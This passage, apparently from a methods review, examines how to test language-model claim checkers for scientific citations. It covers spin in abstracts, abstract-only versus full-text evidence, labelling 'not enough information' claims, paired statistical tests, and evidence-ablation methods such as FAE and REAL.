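Yun and colleagues tested whether spin affects language models' ratings of treatments, using 30 pairs of cancer abstracts from an earlier experiment on clinicians. One abstract in each pair had spin, and researchers had rewritten the other to remove it. The team asked 22 models to rate, from 0 to 10, how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. On average, the models rated the treatment 3.38 points higher when the abstract had spin. Clinicians in the earlier experiment rated it 0.71 points higher, a smaller difference than for any of the 22 models.

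Many of the models could recognise spin when asked about it directly. They were right 67% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97% of the time. Yet when the question was about something else, spin shifted the ratings of even the models that scored above 80% on this task more than it shifted the clinicians' ratings.

The average gap fell from 3.38 to 1.94 when the prompt stated whether the abstract contained spin, and to 1.14 when the model had to decide for itself whether there was spin before giving its rating.

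These remedies worked less reliably on a second set of 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, for which OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the versions without spin. The gap started at 1.99 points. Correct labels reduced it to 1.05, but labels the models produced themselves left it at 2.00. Asking for both steps in one prompt helped less than it had with the cancer abstracts.

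The size of the effect in today's checkers is uncertain, because newer models have replaced the ones tested, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3, and because those models rated benefit instead of judging claims. The rewriting also changed the content of the abstracts as well as their tone. In the breast cancer example, the version without spin adds the number of deaths and the time to treatment failure, so a model could have lowered its rating partly because of these extra results.

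*Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* (Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues, 2026) tested three OpenAI models on a task closer to claim checking, which was to decide whether each of 250 cancer trials had met its primary endpoint. The best model, the December 2024 version of o1, was right 92% of the time when it saw only the abstract's conclusions and 97% when it saw the title and the whole abstract.

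From the abstracts' conclusions alone, o1 judged ten failed trials successful, an error it didn't make with the full abstracts. In six of them, the conclusions didn't mention the primary endpoint. In another, they reported an improvement in a subgroup, and in another they mixed primary and secondary outcomes without saying which was which. The last two had no spin, but o1 mistook the control treatment for the experimental one. A checker that sees only the closing lines of an abstract, as it might in a search snippet, can make the same mistakes.

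The 97% doesn't show that abstracts match their papers. The people who labelled the trials worked from the abstracts too, and opened the paper only if the abstract didn't make the primary endpoint and its result clear. If an abstract misreported the result, the model and the label could both be wrong and still agree.

Showing the primary result may also help people. *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts* (Tsujimoto, Aoki and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which 567 Japanese primary care doctors each read an abstract with or without an overstated conclusion. The researchers added the primary results wherever the original abstract lacked them. They concluded that doctors judge such abstracts soundly when the primary results are included, but 127 of the 286 doctors who saw an overstated conclusion rated its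 validity 5 or more out of 10.

Doctors who had led research projects were better at marking down overstated conclusions, but they also marked down sound ones more often. Warning a checker about spin in its prompt could likewise make it mark down sound conclusions, so a test of such a prompt needs accurate abstracts as well as spun ones.

### How strongly authors word their main result

Authors may also hedge a finding in the discussion and drop the hedge in the abstract. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, looked for this in 14,149 articles from eight journals published by MDPI. GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weights model from OpenAI, rated from 1 to 10 how strongly the authors stated their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusions.

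| Journal | Articles rated | Weakest wording in the discussion? |
|---|---|---|
| *Healthcare* | 2,955 | Yes |
| *Agronomy* | 2,432 | Yes |
| *Sustainability* | 2,303 | Yes |
| *Electronics* | 1,863 | Yes |
| *Social Sciences* | 1,840 | No, similar in all three sections |
| *Molecules* | 1,472 | Yes |
| *Fractal and Fractional* | 1,091 | Yes |
| *Humanities* | 193 | No, similar in all three sections |

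Some journals, including *Healthcare* and *Molecules*, had the strongest wording in their abstracts, while others had it in their conclusions. The *Humanities* sample is small because few of that journal's articles have separate discussion and conclusion sections.

This evidence comes from one model and one publisher. Thelwall collected no human ratings, reasoning that the question was how a model, rather than a person, reads the wording. The model also rated all three sections from a single prompt containing the whole article, so its input included the discussion when it rated the abstract. A model given only the abstract might have rated it differently.

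The study measures wording and doesn't test a checker's verdicts. Its results matter most for claims that depend on how certain a finding is. If authors write "zelmorin prevents migraine" in the abstract and "zelmorin may prevent migraine" in the discussion, a checker that reads only the abstract will accept the unhedged claim.

### Which claims an abstract can settle

Abstracts are usually good enough for checking claims about what a study set out to do and how. In the studies that Li and colleagues collected, mostly of conference abstracts, the stated design matched the full report 95% to 99% of the time. Abstracts are usually good enough for checking the main result too, if they give the figures for the primary outcome. For other kinds of claim, NEI is often the right answer until the checker has read the paper. The examples below again use the invented zelmorin trial.

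| Kind of claim | Example | Can the abstract usually settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and design | "The trial compared zelmorin with placebo." | Yes |
| Main result | "Patients had fewer migraine days on zelmorin than on placebo." | Yes, if it gives the primary result and not just a conclusion |
| Subgroup | "Patients over 65 had fewer migraine days on zelmorin." | No, an average for all patients doesn't settle it |
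| Methods | "Neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking zelmorin." | No, most abstracts omit such details |
| Exact numbers | "Of the 640 patients, 29 dropped out." | Sometimes, but the figure may differ from the one in the paper |
| Limitations | "The trial was too short to show whether the benefit lasts." | Rarely, authors tend to keep these for the discussion |
| Null secondary outcome | "Zelmorin did not improve sleep." | Rarely, authors tend to leave such results out |

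Exact numbers need particular care because abstracts often include them and sometimes get them wrong. In the pharmacy papers that Li and colleagues cite, 25% of the abstracts had at least one inaccurate figure. If a claim repeats such a figure, the abstract supports it even though the full paper doesn't, and the checker can't detect this without opening the paper. When a dose or a death count matters, the checker should look for it in the results tables even if the abstract seems to confirm it.

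## Building a test in which only the evidence changes

To find out how much a claim checker loses when it can't read the whole paper, testers can run it on the same claims with different amounts of text and keep everything else the same. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the claims and decide on the correct verdicts before running any model.
2. Fix the model version, the prompt and the settings.
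3. Run every claim in each evidence condition, including one with no evidence.
4. Record the text that the model actually received.
5. Compare the verdicts claim by claim, not just the total scores.

The second step is easy to get wrong. Sadeghi and colleagues compared GPT-4, given abstracts, with their two-stage pipeline, in which GPT-5.4 reads the abstract and GPT-4 reads passages from the paper. The passage prompt also adds an instruction about which text to trust. A difference in score could therefore come from the text, the model or the prompt.

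Sarol, Ming and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications*, compared GPT-4 with MultiVerS, a smaller model trained to verify scientific claims. To save money, they gave GPT-4 only five retrieved sentences per citation, and it scored 0.65 (micro-F1, which equals accuracy when every claim gets exactly one verdict). The best version of MultiVerS read twenty sentences and scored 0.59. A version that read five, like GPT-4, is a fairer comparison and scored 0.58.

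A cleaner design comes from a related task, finding the right paper for a claim. In *Benchmarking Literature Retrieval for a Model Organism*, Wang, Shaulsky and colleagues (2026) tested whether a search system could find the paper cited by each of 1,656 statements from dictyBase, a database about an amoeba that biologists study. They fixed the system's settings in advance, ran it on abstracts, then added the full texts and compared the results query by query. Where the abstract lacked the evidence, the cited paper moved up the ranking for 46.6% of queries and down for 8.0%, a decline that an average would have hidden.

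The run with no evidence shows how much of its score the checker could have earned without reading. Alvarez, Bennett and Wang (2024), in *Zero-shot Scientific Claim Verification Using LLMs and Citation Text*, tested GPT-4 on claims that the evidence either supported or contradicted. It scored 88% with the abstract and 70% without it, while a checker that always answered "contradicts" would have scored 53%. They didn't allow NEI as an answer in this test. Running the no-evidence test both with and without NEI is useful, because forcing a choice shows how well the model can score by guessing, while allowing NEI shows how often it gives a verdict with nothing to read.

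The fourth step matters because "full text" often means full text where the testers could get it. If the full paper adds 20 points of accuracy but the software obtains it for only 58% of claims, roughly RefVerifier's rate, the measured gain is about 12 points. That is the right figure for someone deciding whether to use the tool, but it understates how much the full text helps when the model receives it. Testers who log what the model received can report both figures.

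### Two correct answers for one claim

An *evidence-relative label* is the correct verdict based only on the text the checker was shown, while a *paper-relative label* is the correct verdict based on the whole cited document. The two differ whenever the answer lies in a part the checker didn't see.

For example, the claim might be "Neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking zelmorin." The abstract of the invented trial doesn't mention blinding. Only the methods section explains that the capsules looked identical and that nobody knew which were which until the trial ended.

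| Text shown | Checker's verdict | By the evidence-relative label | By the paper-relative label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | NEI | Correct | Missed answer |
| Abstract | NEI | Correct | Missed answer |
| Abstract | Supports | Wrong, the text gives no basis for it | Correct |
| Full text | Supports | Correct | Correct |
| Full text | NEI | Missed answer | Missed answer |

When checkers see only the abstract, scoring against the paper-relative label penalises the careful checker and rewards the one that guessed. That label is still better for deciding whether to pay for full papers, because it counts every answer the user fails to get. The evidence-relative label is better for choosing between models, because it doesn't penalise a model for missing text it wasn't given. Once both sets of labels exist, scoring the same verdicts against each requires no further model runs.

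Labeling takes the most work. Each claim has one paper-relative label but needs a separate evidence-relative label for every condition, so 300 claims in four conditions need 1,200 evidence-relative labels. To reduce the work, annotators can instead mark every passage in the paper that would settle the claim by itself. Software can then check whether the text given to the checker includes one of those passages. This fails if the annotators miss a passage or if the evidence is spread over several. It also can't detect a snippet that misleads because of where the search engine cut it.

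*Peerify* (2026), a benchmark of claims made in peer reviews, uses labels based on the whole manuscript. In one example, a reviewer complains that the manuscript lacks an ablation study (a test of what happens when parts of a system are removed), but it has a section on one, so the correct label is "not supported". A checker given only the abstract should answer NEI. Reusing these claims to test checkers on abstracts would therefore require new labels.

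The test also needs a rule for partial support, as RefVerifier's two scores on SciFact showed. Wang and colleagues had a language model, Llama 3.3, judge what each cited abstract supported. Of 1,857 claim–paper pairs, it judged that the abstract supported the claim in full detail in 816, supported only the core of the claim in 654, and gave too little evidence in 387. Experts didn't review these labels, so the counts are approximate, but the rule would determine the correct verdict for about a third of the pairs.

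### When the labels come from abstracts

If annotators judged the claims against abstracts, a correct answer based on the full paper can be scored as wrong. SCitance has this problem. Alvarez and colleagues built it from SciFact by replacing the short claims with the citation sentences they came from, but they kept the labels, which SciFact's annotators had assigned by reading abstracts.

Of the 91 claims in the SCitance test set, 17 are labelled NEI (not enough information). If the full papers settle 10 of those 17, a checker that read the papers and made no mistakes would score 81 out of 91, or 89%, because its 10 correct verdicts would not match the labels. If the papers settled all 17, it would score 81%. Sadeghi and colleagues used these labels to score a pipeline that opens the full paper only when the abstract doesn't seem to settle the claim, and the labels are least reliable for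 those claims. An expert could check the 17 claims against the full papers fairly quickly.

A second weakness of SCitance's labels is that SciFact's annotators judged the short claims, not the longer sentences that SCitance uses. They could write up to three claims from one sentence, and an abstract may support one without supporting the rest. For example, the label "supports" may be right for the short claim "Zelmorin prevents migraine" but wrong for the original sentence, "Zelmorin prevents migraine and is safe in older patients".

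### Where the NEI claims come from

A test needs claims that the evidence neither supports nor refutes, and there are four common ways to get them. Each can make the test easier than real use or introduce wrong labels.

The easiest method is to pair a claim with an abstract from another paper. If the tester picks the abstract at random, the checker can often spot the mismatch from the topic alone. It can't do that when an author has cited a relevant paper that doesn't settle the claim. Abstracts on the same topic make a harder test, but some of them may settle the claim.

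Wadden, Lo and colleagues (2022) faced this problem on a large scale in *SciFact-Open*, where systems must find evidence for 279 claims among 500,000 abstracts, or about 140 million possible pairs. Annotators read the 732 pairs in which four existing systems were most confident of finding evidence, and found it in 251. Adding 209 pairs already known from SciFact brought the total to 460. The dataset treats every other pair as NEI, so a new system loses marks for finding evidence that the first four missed.

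To estimate this penalty, the team rescored each of the four systems as if nobody had annotated the pairs that only it had contributed. Three lost about 15% of their F1 score, which combines the share of a system's findings that are correct with the share of the evidence it finds. The fourth lost 1.5%. A system tested after the annotation is finished may face a similar handicap.

**Removed sentences.** Another method is to delete part of the evidence that settles a claim. What remains is still on topic, so the checker has to detect that something is missing. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues did this in *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (2022), using three sets of Wikipedia claims. Software deleted a sentence or a phrase, and three annotators then judged whether the remaining evidence was still enough.

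In 775 of 3,000 cases, the shortened text was still sufficient to judge the claim, so labelling every shortened text "not enough information" (NEI) would have produced 775 wrong labels. The text remained sufficient in 19% of cases after the software deleted a whole sentence and in 31% after it deleted only a phrase. For example, one claim is that Efraim Diveroli was sentenced to federal prison. The evidence gives the length of the sentence as four years, but it still supports the claim if that number is deleted.

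These rates don't carry over directly to other tests, because the team chose its cases so that three models agreed the evidence was sufficient in a third of them, agreed it was insufficient in another third, and disagreed in the rest. Remaining evidence is probably a bigger problem in scientific papers, where deleting one sentence may leave two others that say the same thing.

**Altered claims.** Testers can also keep the evidence and change the claim. Adding a detail that the source doesn't mention, such as a dose or an age group, turns a supported claim into one that the source leaves open. VitaminC, one of the datasets that Atanasova and colleagues used, has more natural examples based on Wikipedia edits that added or removed a fact. Its creators wrote claims that one version of the edited sentence settles and the other leaves open.

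The danger is that the altered claims sound different from the rest. SCitance shows how this can happen, although its altered claims are contradictions. Alvarez and colleagues produced all 225 contradicted claims by having GPT-3.5 reverse the meaning of supported sentences, but left the supported and open claims as their authors wrote them. One original sentence put about 90% of sudden infant deaths in the first six months of life, and GPT-3.5 changed the figure to 10%. A model that knows a little about the subject can reject the altered claim without an abstract.

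GPT-4 scored 70% without abstracts, and Alvarez and colleagues concluded from this that the edits hadn't introduced significant bias. Mocan and colleagues disagree, writing that obvious negations inflate scores on SCitance. The 70% is well above the 53% that a model would score by always giving the same answer, which suggests that the sentences alone contain some clue to the correct answer. But it doesn't show whether GPT-4 relied on their wording or on its own knowledge.

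SciFact looks better in this respect. The expert who wrote its negations avoided obvious words such as "not". When Wadden and colleagues trained a model on the claims alone, it chose the right one of three verdicts 44.5% of the time, compared with 41% for always answering "supports". But that 2020 model had much less knowledge than current ones, so the test is worth repeating.

The most realistic method is to take real citations and have experts decide which claims the source neither supports nor contradicts. SciFact did this with abstracts, and Sarol and colleagues did it with full papers. Their dataset, Citation-Integrity, covers 3,063 citations of 100 highly cited biomedical papers. Life sciences students annotated the citations and labelled 61% of them accurate.

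The method is slow, and annotators can miss evidence in a long paper. Their categories may also not match a checker's verdicts. Sarol and colleagues counted only irrelevant citations as NEI (217, or 7%). They put another 243 citations, whose source was relevant but didn't fully support the statement, in a "not accurate" class. Most of those are also NEI by the definition used here, and adding them would raise the share to 15%. Only 92 of the roughly 900 citations in the "not accurate" class contradict their source. A checker that correctly answered NEI for many of the others would be marked wrong, so anyone who reuses the dataset should use the original, finer categories.

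Experts also need a rule for evidence that is broader or narrower than the claim. Annotators for SciFact-Open examined 206 claim-evidence pairs and found such a mismatch in 91. Under the dataset's rules, evidence for a special case counts as support, while evidence for a broader statement counts as NEI. An abstract showing that teaching hospitals prolong the lives of women with gynaecological cancer therefore counts as support for the claim that teaching hospitals provide better care. The test would mark a stricter checker wrong for answering NEI, although many users would prefer that answer.

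### Claims that never enter the test

Leaving certain claims out of a test can also hide how much missing text reduces accuracy. If the testers keep only claims that the abstract settles, a perfect reader scores 100% with or without the rest of the paper, and the full text appears to add nothing.

The dictyBase results show how large this effect can be. Wang and colleagues scored each search by the rank of the cited paper, with 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, and 0 for anything below tenth. The figures are averages for the papers whose full text they had.

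| What the abstract supports | Pairs | Score with abstracts only | Score with full texts added | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim in detail | 707 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| Only the core of the claim | 585 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Too little | 350 | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.22 |

Across all three groups, the average gain in search from full texts was about 0.11. A test made up only of the first group would have shown a gain of 0.04. The same selection would also understate the gain in a test of verdicts.

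Few testers select claims this way on purpose, but ordinary choices have the same effect. Most of the citation sentences behind SciFact cite only one paper, because its creators found that such sentences tend to yield specific claims that are easy to verify. Sarol and colleagues left out citations whose evidence was in a table, a figure or the supplementary material, which they note are fairly common. An abstract is least likely to be enough for those claims, so their comparison of abstracts with passages from the full paper may make abstracts look better than they are.

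Comparing an abstract with a full paper requires both, so testers have to drop claims whose papers are behind a paywall, where users most often have to rely on the abstract. Testers should report how many claims they dropped and why, and run the abstract-only condition on those claims too. If the checker's verdicts on them are very different from its abstract-only verdicts on the other claims, the main result may not apply to the dropped claims.

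### How many claims a paired test needs

When the same claims appear in both conditions, only those that the checker gets right in one and wrong in the other help to show which condition is better.

Suppose a checker judges 100 claims twice. It gets 13 right only with the full text and 7 right only with the abstract, so the full text raises accuracy by 6 points. If the extra text made no real difference, each of these 20 disagreements would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The exact McNemar test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 13 to 7:

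p = 2 × [C(20,13) + C(20,14) + … + C(20,20)] / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.26,

where C(20,13) is the number of ways to choose 13 items out of 20. Chance alone would produce such a split about a quarter of the time, so the 6 points are weak evidence. With 20 disagreements, the split has to reach 15 to 5 before p falls below the usual threshold of 0.05. A split of 130 to 70 has the same proportions as 13 to 7, but p is below 0.0001.

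If disagreements between the two conditions truly split 65 to 35, a test needs about 90 of them for an 80% chance of reaching p < 0.05. If the conditions disagree on one claim in five, the test needs about 450 claims, nearly five times as many as the SCitance test set has.

In Citation-Integrity, MultiVerS scored 0.56 when it read the title and abstract and 0.59 when it read twenty retrieved sentences. Sarol and colleagues found that the difference wasn't significant using McNemar's test. But the retriever found only about half of the sentences that annotators had marked as evidence, so the full paper had little chance to help, and the result doesn't show that the two kinds of evidence are equally good.

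Two things can make a result look firmer than it is. First, language models sometimes give different answers to identical input, so testers should run one condition twice. If two identical runs disagree on 15 claims, 20 disagreements between abstract and full text are weak evidence that the text made a difference. Second, checkers tend to get claims about the same paper right or wrong together. Citation-Integrity has a median of 27 citations per cited paper, and if a PDF converter garbles one paper's text, many of its verdicts may change at once. McNemar's test would count each change as separate evidence. It is safer to draw whole papers at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the difference, repeating this thousands of times to see how much it varies.

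### Why overall accuracy isn't enough

MultiVerS's F1 score for irrelevant citations rose from 0.20 with abstracts to 0.42 with retrieved sentences, while its score for accurate citations stayed at 0.69. Its overall score barely changed because few citations are irrelevant.

GPT-4 had the best overall score in the same study, as of February 2024, but its F1 score for inaccurate citations was only 0.09. It missed nearly all of them, although catching them is the main purpose of a citation checker. It still came first because most of the citations were accurate and it recognised 90% of those.

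A test should therefore report *recall* for each verdict, which is the share of claims of each kind (supported, contradicted or open) that the checker labels correctly. It should also include the *confusion matrix*, a table of how often the checker gave each verdict to each kind of claim. If recall shows that a checker missed 40% of the open claims, the matrix shows how many of those it called supported and how many it called contradicted.

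Recall for each verdict also lets readers adjust for the mix of claims. If a checker gets a share s of the settled claims right and a share n of the open ones, and open claims make up a share q of the test, then

accuracy = (1 − q)s + qn.

Suppose checker A is bold, with s = 0.9 and n = 0.5, and checker B is cautious, with s = 0.7 and n = 0.9. Their ranking depends on the dataset:

| Share of open claims | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
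|---|---|---|
| 7%, as in Citation-Integrity | 87% | 71% |
| 19%, as in the SCitance test set | 83% | 74% |
| 37%, as in SciFact | 75% | 77% |
| 61%, as for abstracts of papers in CIViC | 66% | 82% |

The two tools perform equally well when a third of the claims are open. Someone who chose A because it scored higher on SCitance would have the worse tool for checking CIViC entries against abstracts.

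The ranking of real systems reverses in a similar way. On SciFact-Open's well-studied claims, for which the collection holds plenty of evidence, VerT5erini had an F1 score of 43 out of 100 and MultiVerS had 35. On less-studied claims, VerT5erini fell to 32 and MultiVerS rose to 65. VerT5erini reports evidence readily, which helps when there is a lot to find, but most of what it reports is wrong when there is little.

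## Checking that the verdict depends on the evidence

A checker that memorized answers in training can keep most of its score when most of a paper is removed. Suppose the full papers settle all 100 claims in a test, but the abstracts settle only 40. The checker is always right when the text settles a claim, and otherwise it gives a memorized answer, which is right 80% of the time. Scored against the full papers, it gets 100 claims right with the full text and 88 with the abstracts, 40 from the text and 48 from memory. Removing the body of the papers therefore seems to affect only 12 claims, although the abstracts leave 60 unsettled.

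The model can't recall papers published after its training ended. If it answers NEI whenever the abstract of such a paper leaves a claim open, it gets 40 claims right with the abstracts, a drop of 60 points. The same can happen with obscure papers that the model never saw. A tester who used only well-known older papers would miss this drop, even if every evidence condition used the same claims.

### How much models answer from memory

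A model can score well from memory alone. Vazhentsev and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judge claims from nine datasets without any evidence. It averaged 84.0 on a measure of how well a model separates true claims from false ones, where 100 is perfect. Microsoft's much smaller Phi-4-mini averaged 76.5 with retrieved evidence. GPT-4.1 did better on every dataset except a multilingual one, where it scored 62.8 and Phi-4-mini scored 73.0.

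Overall accuracy can hide how much a model relies on memory. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, gave Alibaba's Qwen3-14B 2,554 AVeriTeC claims without evidence, then repeated the test with the names masked. Accuracy fell only from 71.0% to 67.8%, but the share of true claims the model recognised fell from 42% to 13%. About 68% of the claims were false, so a model that called every claim false would have scored about as well as Qwen3-14B did with the names masked.

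Masking also removes information that anyone would need to judge a claim. In one case, the software mistook COVID-19 for a person's name, so the masked claim said that an unnamed country had developed a vaccine to fight an unnamed person. This loss of information therefore explains some of the drop. But Lu and Setiawan also tested an older model, whose training ended before the outcomes were known, and its results moved in the opposite direction, which makes memory the more likely explanation for much of the drop.

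Wrong memories do more harm, because a model can stick to them even when it is given correct evidence. Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) asked seven models about each claim several times without evidence (*Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*). They then supplied the correct evidence for the claims on which a model had given the same wrong answer every time. The models corrected only 25% (GPT-4o-mini) to 44% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) of these errors.

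Models that were more accurate without evidence weren't always better at correcting their errors when given it. Qwen3-32B was right 88% of the time without evidence but corrected only 30% of its consistent errors, while DeepSeek-V3 was right 64% of the time and corrected 41%. Failing to correct errors matters most when a paper overturns an accepted finding, because the model has probably learned the old one.

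### Removing the sentences a verdict rests on

*Evidence ablation* means removing the evidence behind a verdict to see whether the verdict changes. Atanasova and colleagues did this in 2022 with evidence that annotators had picked out. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, published in November 2026, Deng, Cao and colleagues remove whatever the checker itself cites. Their method, Fact-Ablated Evaluation (FAE), works as follows:

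1. The model reads a claim and a document with numbered sentences. It gives a verdict and lists the sentences that justify it.
2. The software deletes those sentences.
3. The model judges the same claim again using what is left.
4. The software deletes any sentences the model cites this time, and the cycle repeats for a fixed number of rounds.

The test uses only claims that the original document supports or contradicts. A checker that relies on the document should switch to NEI when the evidence is removed. Scoring still uses the original labels, so that checker's accuracy should fall to zero.

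Let a₀ be the accuracy before any removal, aᵣ the accuracy after round r, and R the number of rounds. The share of the original accuracy that remains after round r is

gᵣ = aᵣ / a₀.

The three measures are

immediate sensitivity = 1 − g₁,

end-state retention = 1 − g_R,

ideal offset = 1 − (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_R) / R.

Suppose a hypothetical checker has an accuracy of 0.80 with all the evidence, then 0.60, 0.50 and 0.48 after three successive rounds of removal. Its immediate sensitivity is the share of accuracy lost after the first round, 1 − 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.25. Its end-state retention is the share lost by the last round, 1 − 0.48 / 0.80 = 0.40. Its ideal offset is 1 minus the average accuracy after removal, 1 − 1.58 / 3 ≈ 0.47. A checker that always answered NEI from the first removal onward would score 1 on all three measures.

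The name "end-state retention" is confusing, since a high value means that the checker retained little. The ideal offset has a more serious problem, because it uses raw accuracy and so gives a better score to a checker that was often wrong to begin with. On Climate-FEVER, a set of climate claims, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite has a higher ideal offset than GPT-4o-mini, 94 against 93 on a scale of 100, but its initial accuracy was only 49%, compared with 65% for GPT-4o-mini. On average, GPT-4o-mini kept 11% of its initial accuracy and Gemini kept 12%, so the order reverses when each model is measured against its own starting point.

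### What the models did when their evidence was gone

Deng, Cao and colleagues ran four rounds on four datasets. The table gives the results for FEVER and SciFact as percentages.

| Dataset | Model | Initial accuracy | Immediate sensitivity | End-state retention | Ideal offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | GPT-4o-mini | 87 | 55 | 78 | 71 |
| FEVER | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81 | 75 | 98 | 91 |
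| FEVER | Qwen 2.5 32B | 83 | 67 | 95 | 85 |
| FEVER | Llama 3.1 8B | 83 | 44 | 68 | 63 |
| SciFact | GPT-4o-mini | 83 | 63 | 99 | 87 |
| SciFact | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 77 | 76 | 98 | 92 |
| SciFact | Qwen 2.5 32B | 76 | 74 | 100 | 92 |
| SciFact | Llama 3.1 8B | 83 | 48 | 93 | 76 |

GPT-4o-mini was the most accurate model on FEVER, but when the sentences it had cited were removed, it still gave the original correct verdict on about 39% of the claims. After four rounds of removal, it still did so on 19%, compared with 27% for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama also had the lowest immediate sensitivity on Climate-FEVER and on Check-COVID, a set of claims about COVID-19. The models switched between "supports" and "contradicts" at most about 3% of the time, so the falls in accuracy mostly reflect a move to "not enough information" (NEI). All four models are old, and nobody has published the same test on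 their current successors.

Deng, Cao and colleagues conclude that the models rely more on memory than on the evidence. The SciFact results don't fit that conclusion well. Deleting sentences doesn't erase a model's memory, yet almost all the original verdicts had changed by the fourth round. If a verdict stays the same after the first deletion but changes by the fourth, it's more likely that some evidence remained after the first than that the model was relying on memory. But abstracts are short, so four rounds may leave too little text for even a model with a strong memory to answer anything but NEI. The FEVER results are better evidence of memory, because many verdicts stayed the same to the end.

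The team also compared the models' internal states. As the team removed the sentences, the base model's state became more like its state when it judged the claim with no document. This would happen if the model relied on memory, but it could also happen if it didn't, because a document with fewer sentences is more like no document.

### Training with and without the evidence

The same team developed a training method called REAL (Rigorous Evidence Ablation Learning). The model sees each training claim twice. First, it gets the whole document and learns to give the correct verdict and cite the evidence. Then it gets the document without the evidence sentences and learns to answer NEI and cite nothing.

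Atanasova and colleagues had already trained models on evidence with parts deleted. This improved the models' detection of missing evidence by up to 17.8 F1 points and their ordinary fact-checking by up to 2.6 points.

Deng, Cao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on FEVER alone. They compared it with the untrained model and with a version given standard fine-tuning, which uses only complete evidence. The figures are again percentages.

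| Test set | Accuracy, untrained | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, REAL | Sensitivity, untrained | Sensitivity, standard | Sensitivity, REAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 83 | 96 | 96 | 44 | 11 | 99 |
| SciFact | 83 | 90 | 89 | 48 | 10 | 92 |
| Climate-FEVER | 69 | 84 | 75 | 37 | 4 | 96 |
| Check-COVID | 83 | 88 | 89 | 45 | 9 | 93 |

Standard fine-tuning made the model more accurate on every dataset but much less responsive to missing evidence. Anyone who chose a checker by accuracy alone could easily pick this one. The standard training set had no NEI examples, so the model may have stopped using that verdict. The lower responsiveness therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning made the model use its memory more.

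REAL's main drawback was lower accuracy on Climate-FEVER, about 10 points below standard fine-tuning. Some of the correct verdicts it lost may have come from luck or memorization. The team also trained a version with the same improved evidence annotations as REAL but without the second, evidence-free copy of each claim. That version scored 85% on Climate-FEVER, against 75% for REAL. Counting only correct verdicts that cited at least one correct evidence sentence, the scores were 75% and 69%, so REAL also lost some verdicts that were backed by correct evidence.

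REAL's near-perfect sensitivity is less impressive than it looks, because the training teaches the same response that the test counts as correct. The tests also left out claims that were unresolved from the start. A model can learn to recognise how testers made the "not enough information" (NEI) examples rather than judge whether evidence is sufficient.

In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on data in which a fixed marker replaced the evidence in every NEI example. The model detected the marker every time, but on 54 cases in which people had confirmed that related evidence left the claim open, it answered NEI only 1% of the time, down from 96% before the training. When the NEI training examples instead contained related but insufficient text, the figure was 90%. REAL's examples are closer to this second kind because the rest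 of the document stays in place, but REAL still needs to be tested on claims that real papers leave open.

### When an unchanged verdict is correct

The main objection to FAE is that other sentences may still settle the claim after the cited one is deleted. Suppose the zelmorin abstract gives the reduction in migraine days in one sentence and concludes in another that the drug reduced migraine frequency. If a checker cites the first sentence and the software deletes it, "supports" is still the correct verdict on the remaining text, but FAE counts it as a failure.

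The evidence left after a deletion is often still enough for a verdict. Atanasova and colleagues had people judge 1,000 cases in which three older models (BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT) all kept their verdict after a deletion. The remaining evidence was enough in 570 of them. For whole sentences deleted from FEVER evidence, it was enough in 81 of 200 cases. When all three models switched to "not enough information" (NEI), the annotators agreed in 972 of 1,000 cases. A changed verdict is therefore good evidence that the deletion removed something important, but an unchanged verdict needs checking, because the remaining evidence may or may not be enough.

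The kind of detail removed also makes a difference. The models noticed missing dates 63% of the time but missing adverbs only 21%. For example, a source with the word "heavily" removed no longer supports the claim that a writer "heavily revised" a screenplay. Claims about research often depend on words like this.

Whole documents probably contain more repetition than the short evidence sets that Atanasova and colleagues used. Qiu and colleagues audited 122 SciFact examples, most of them a single sentence from the right abstract that was not supposed to settle the claim. Only 3.3% were unsuitable, which is mostly reassuring. But an abstract may have eight sentences left after the evidence is removed. If each had an independent 3.3% chance of settling the claim, nearly a quarter of such abstracts would still contain a sentence that settles it.

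Deng, Cao and colleagues address this problem by looking for evidence that the annotators missed. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen 2.5 32B each select the sentences that bear on a claim, and the researchers add any sentence that most of the models select to the evidence. When REAL deletes the evidence, it deletes these sentences too. This makes the training labels more reliable, although all three models may miss the same sentence.

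The vote doesn't answer the objection to the test, because the team applied it only to REAL's training data. In FAE, the software deletes only what the checker cites. On FEVER, GPT-4o-mini initially cited 70% of the evidence sentences that annotators had marked, so many of the rest probably remained in the next round. Repeating the deletion helps, so end-state retention is more trustworthy than immediate sensitivity. The team acknowledges that some evidence may remain.

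GPT-4o-mini kept 45% of its correct FEVER verdicts after the first deletion. If the remaining text still justified 40% of those, as in the FEVER cases that Atanasova and colleagues checked, the share kept without justification would fall to about 27%, which is still a serious failure rate but much lower than FAE suggests. The true figure could be higher or lower because the models and cases differ, and finding it would require reading the remaining text.

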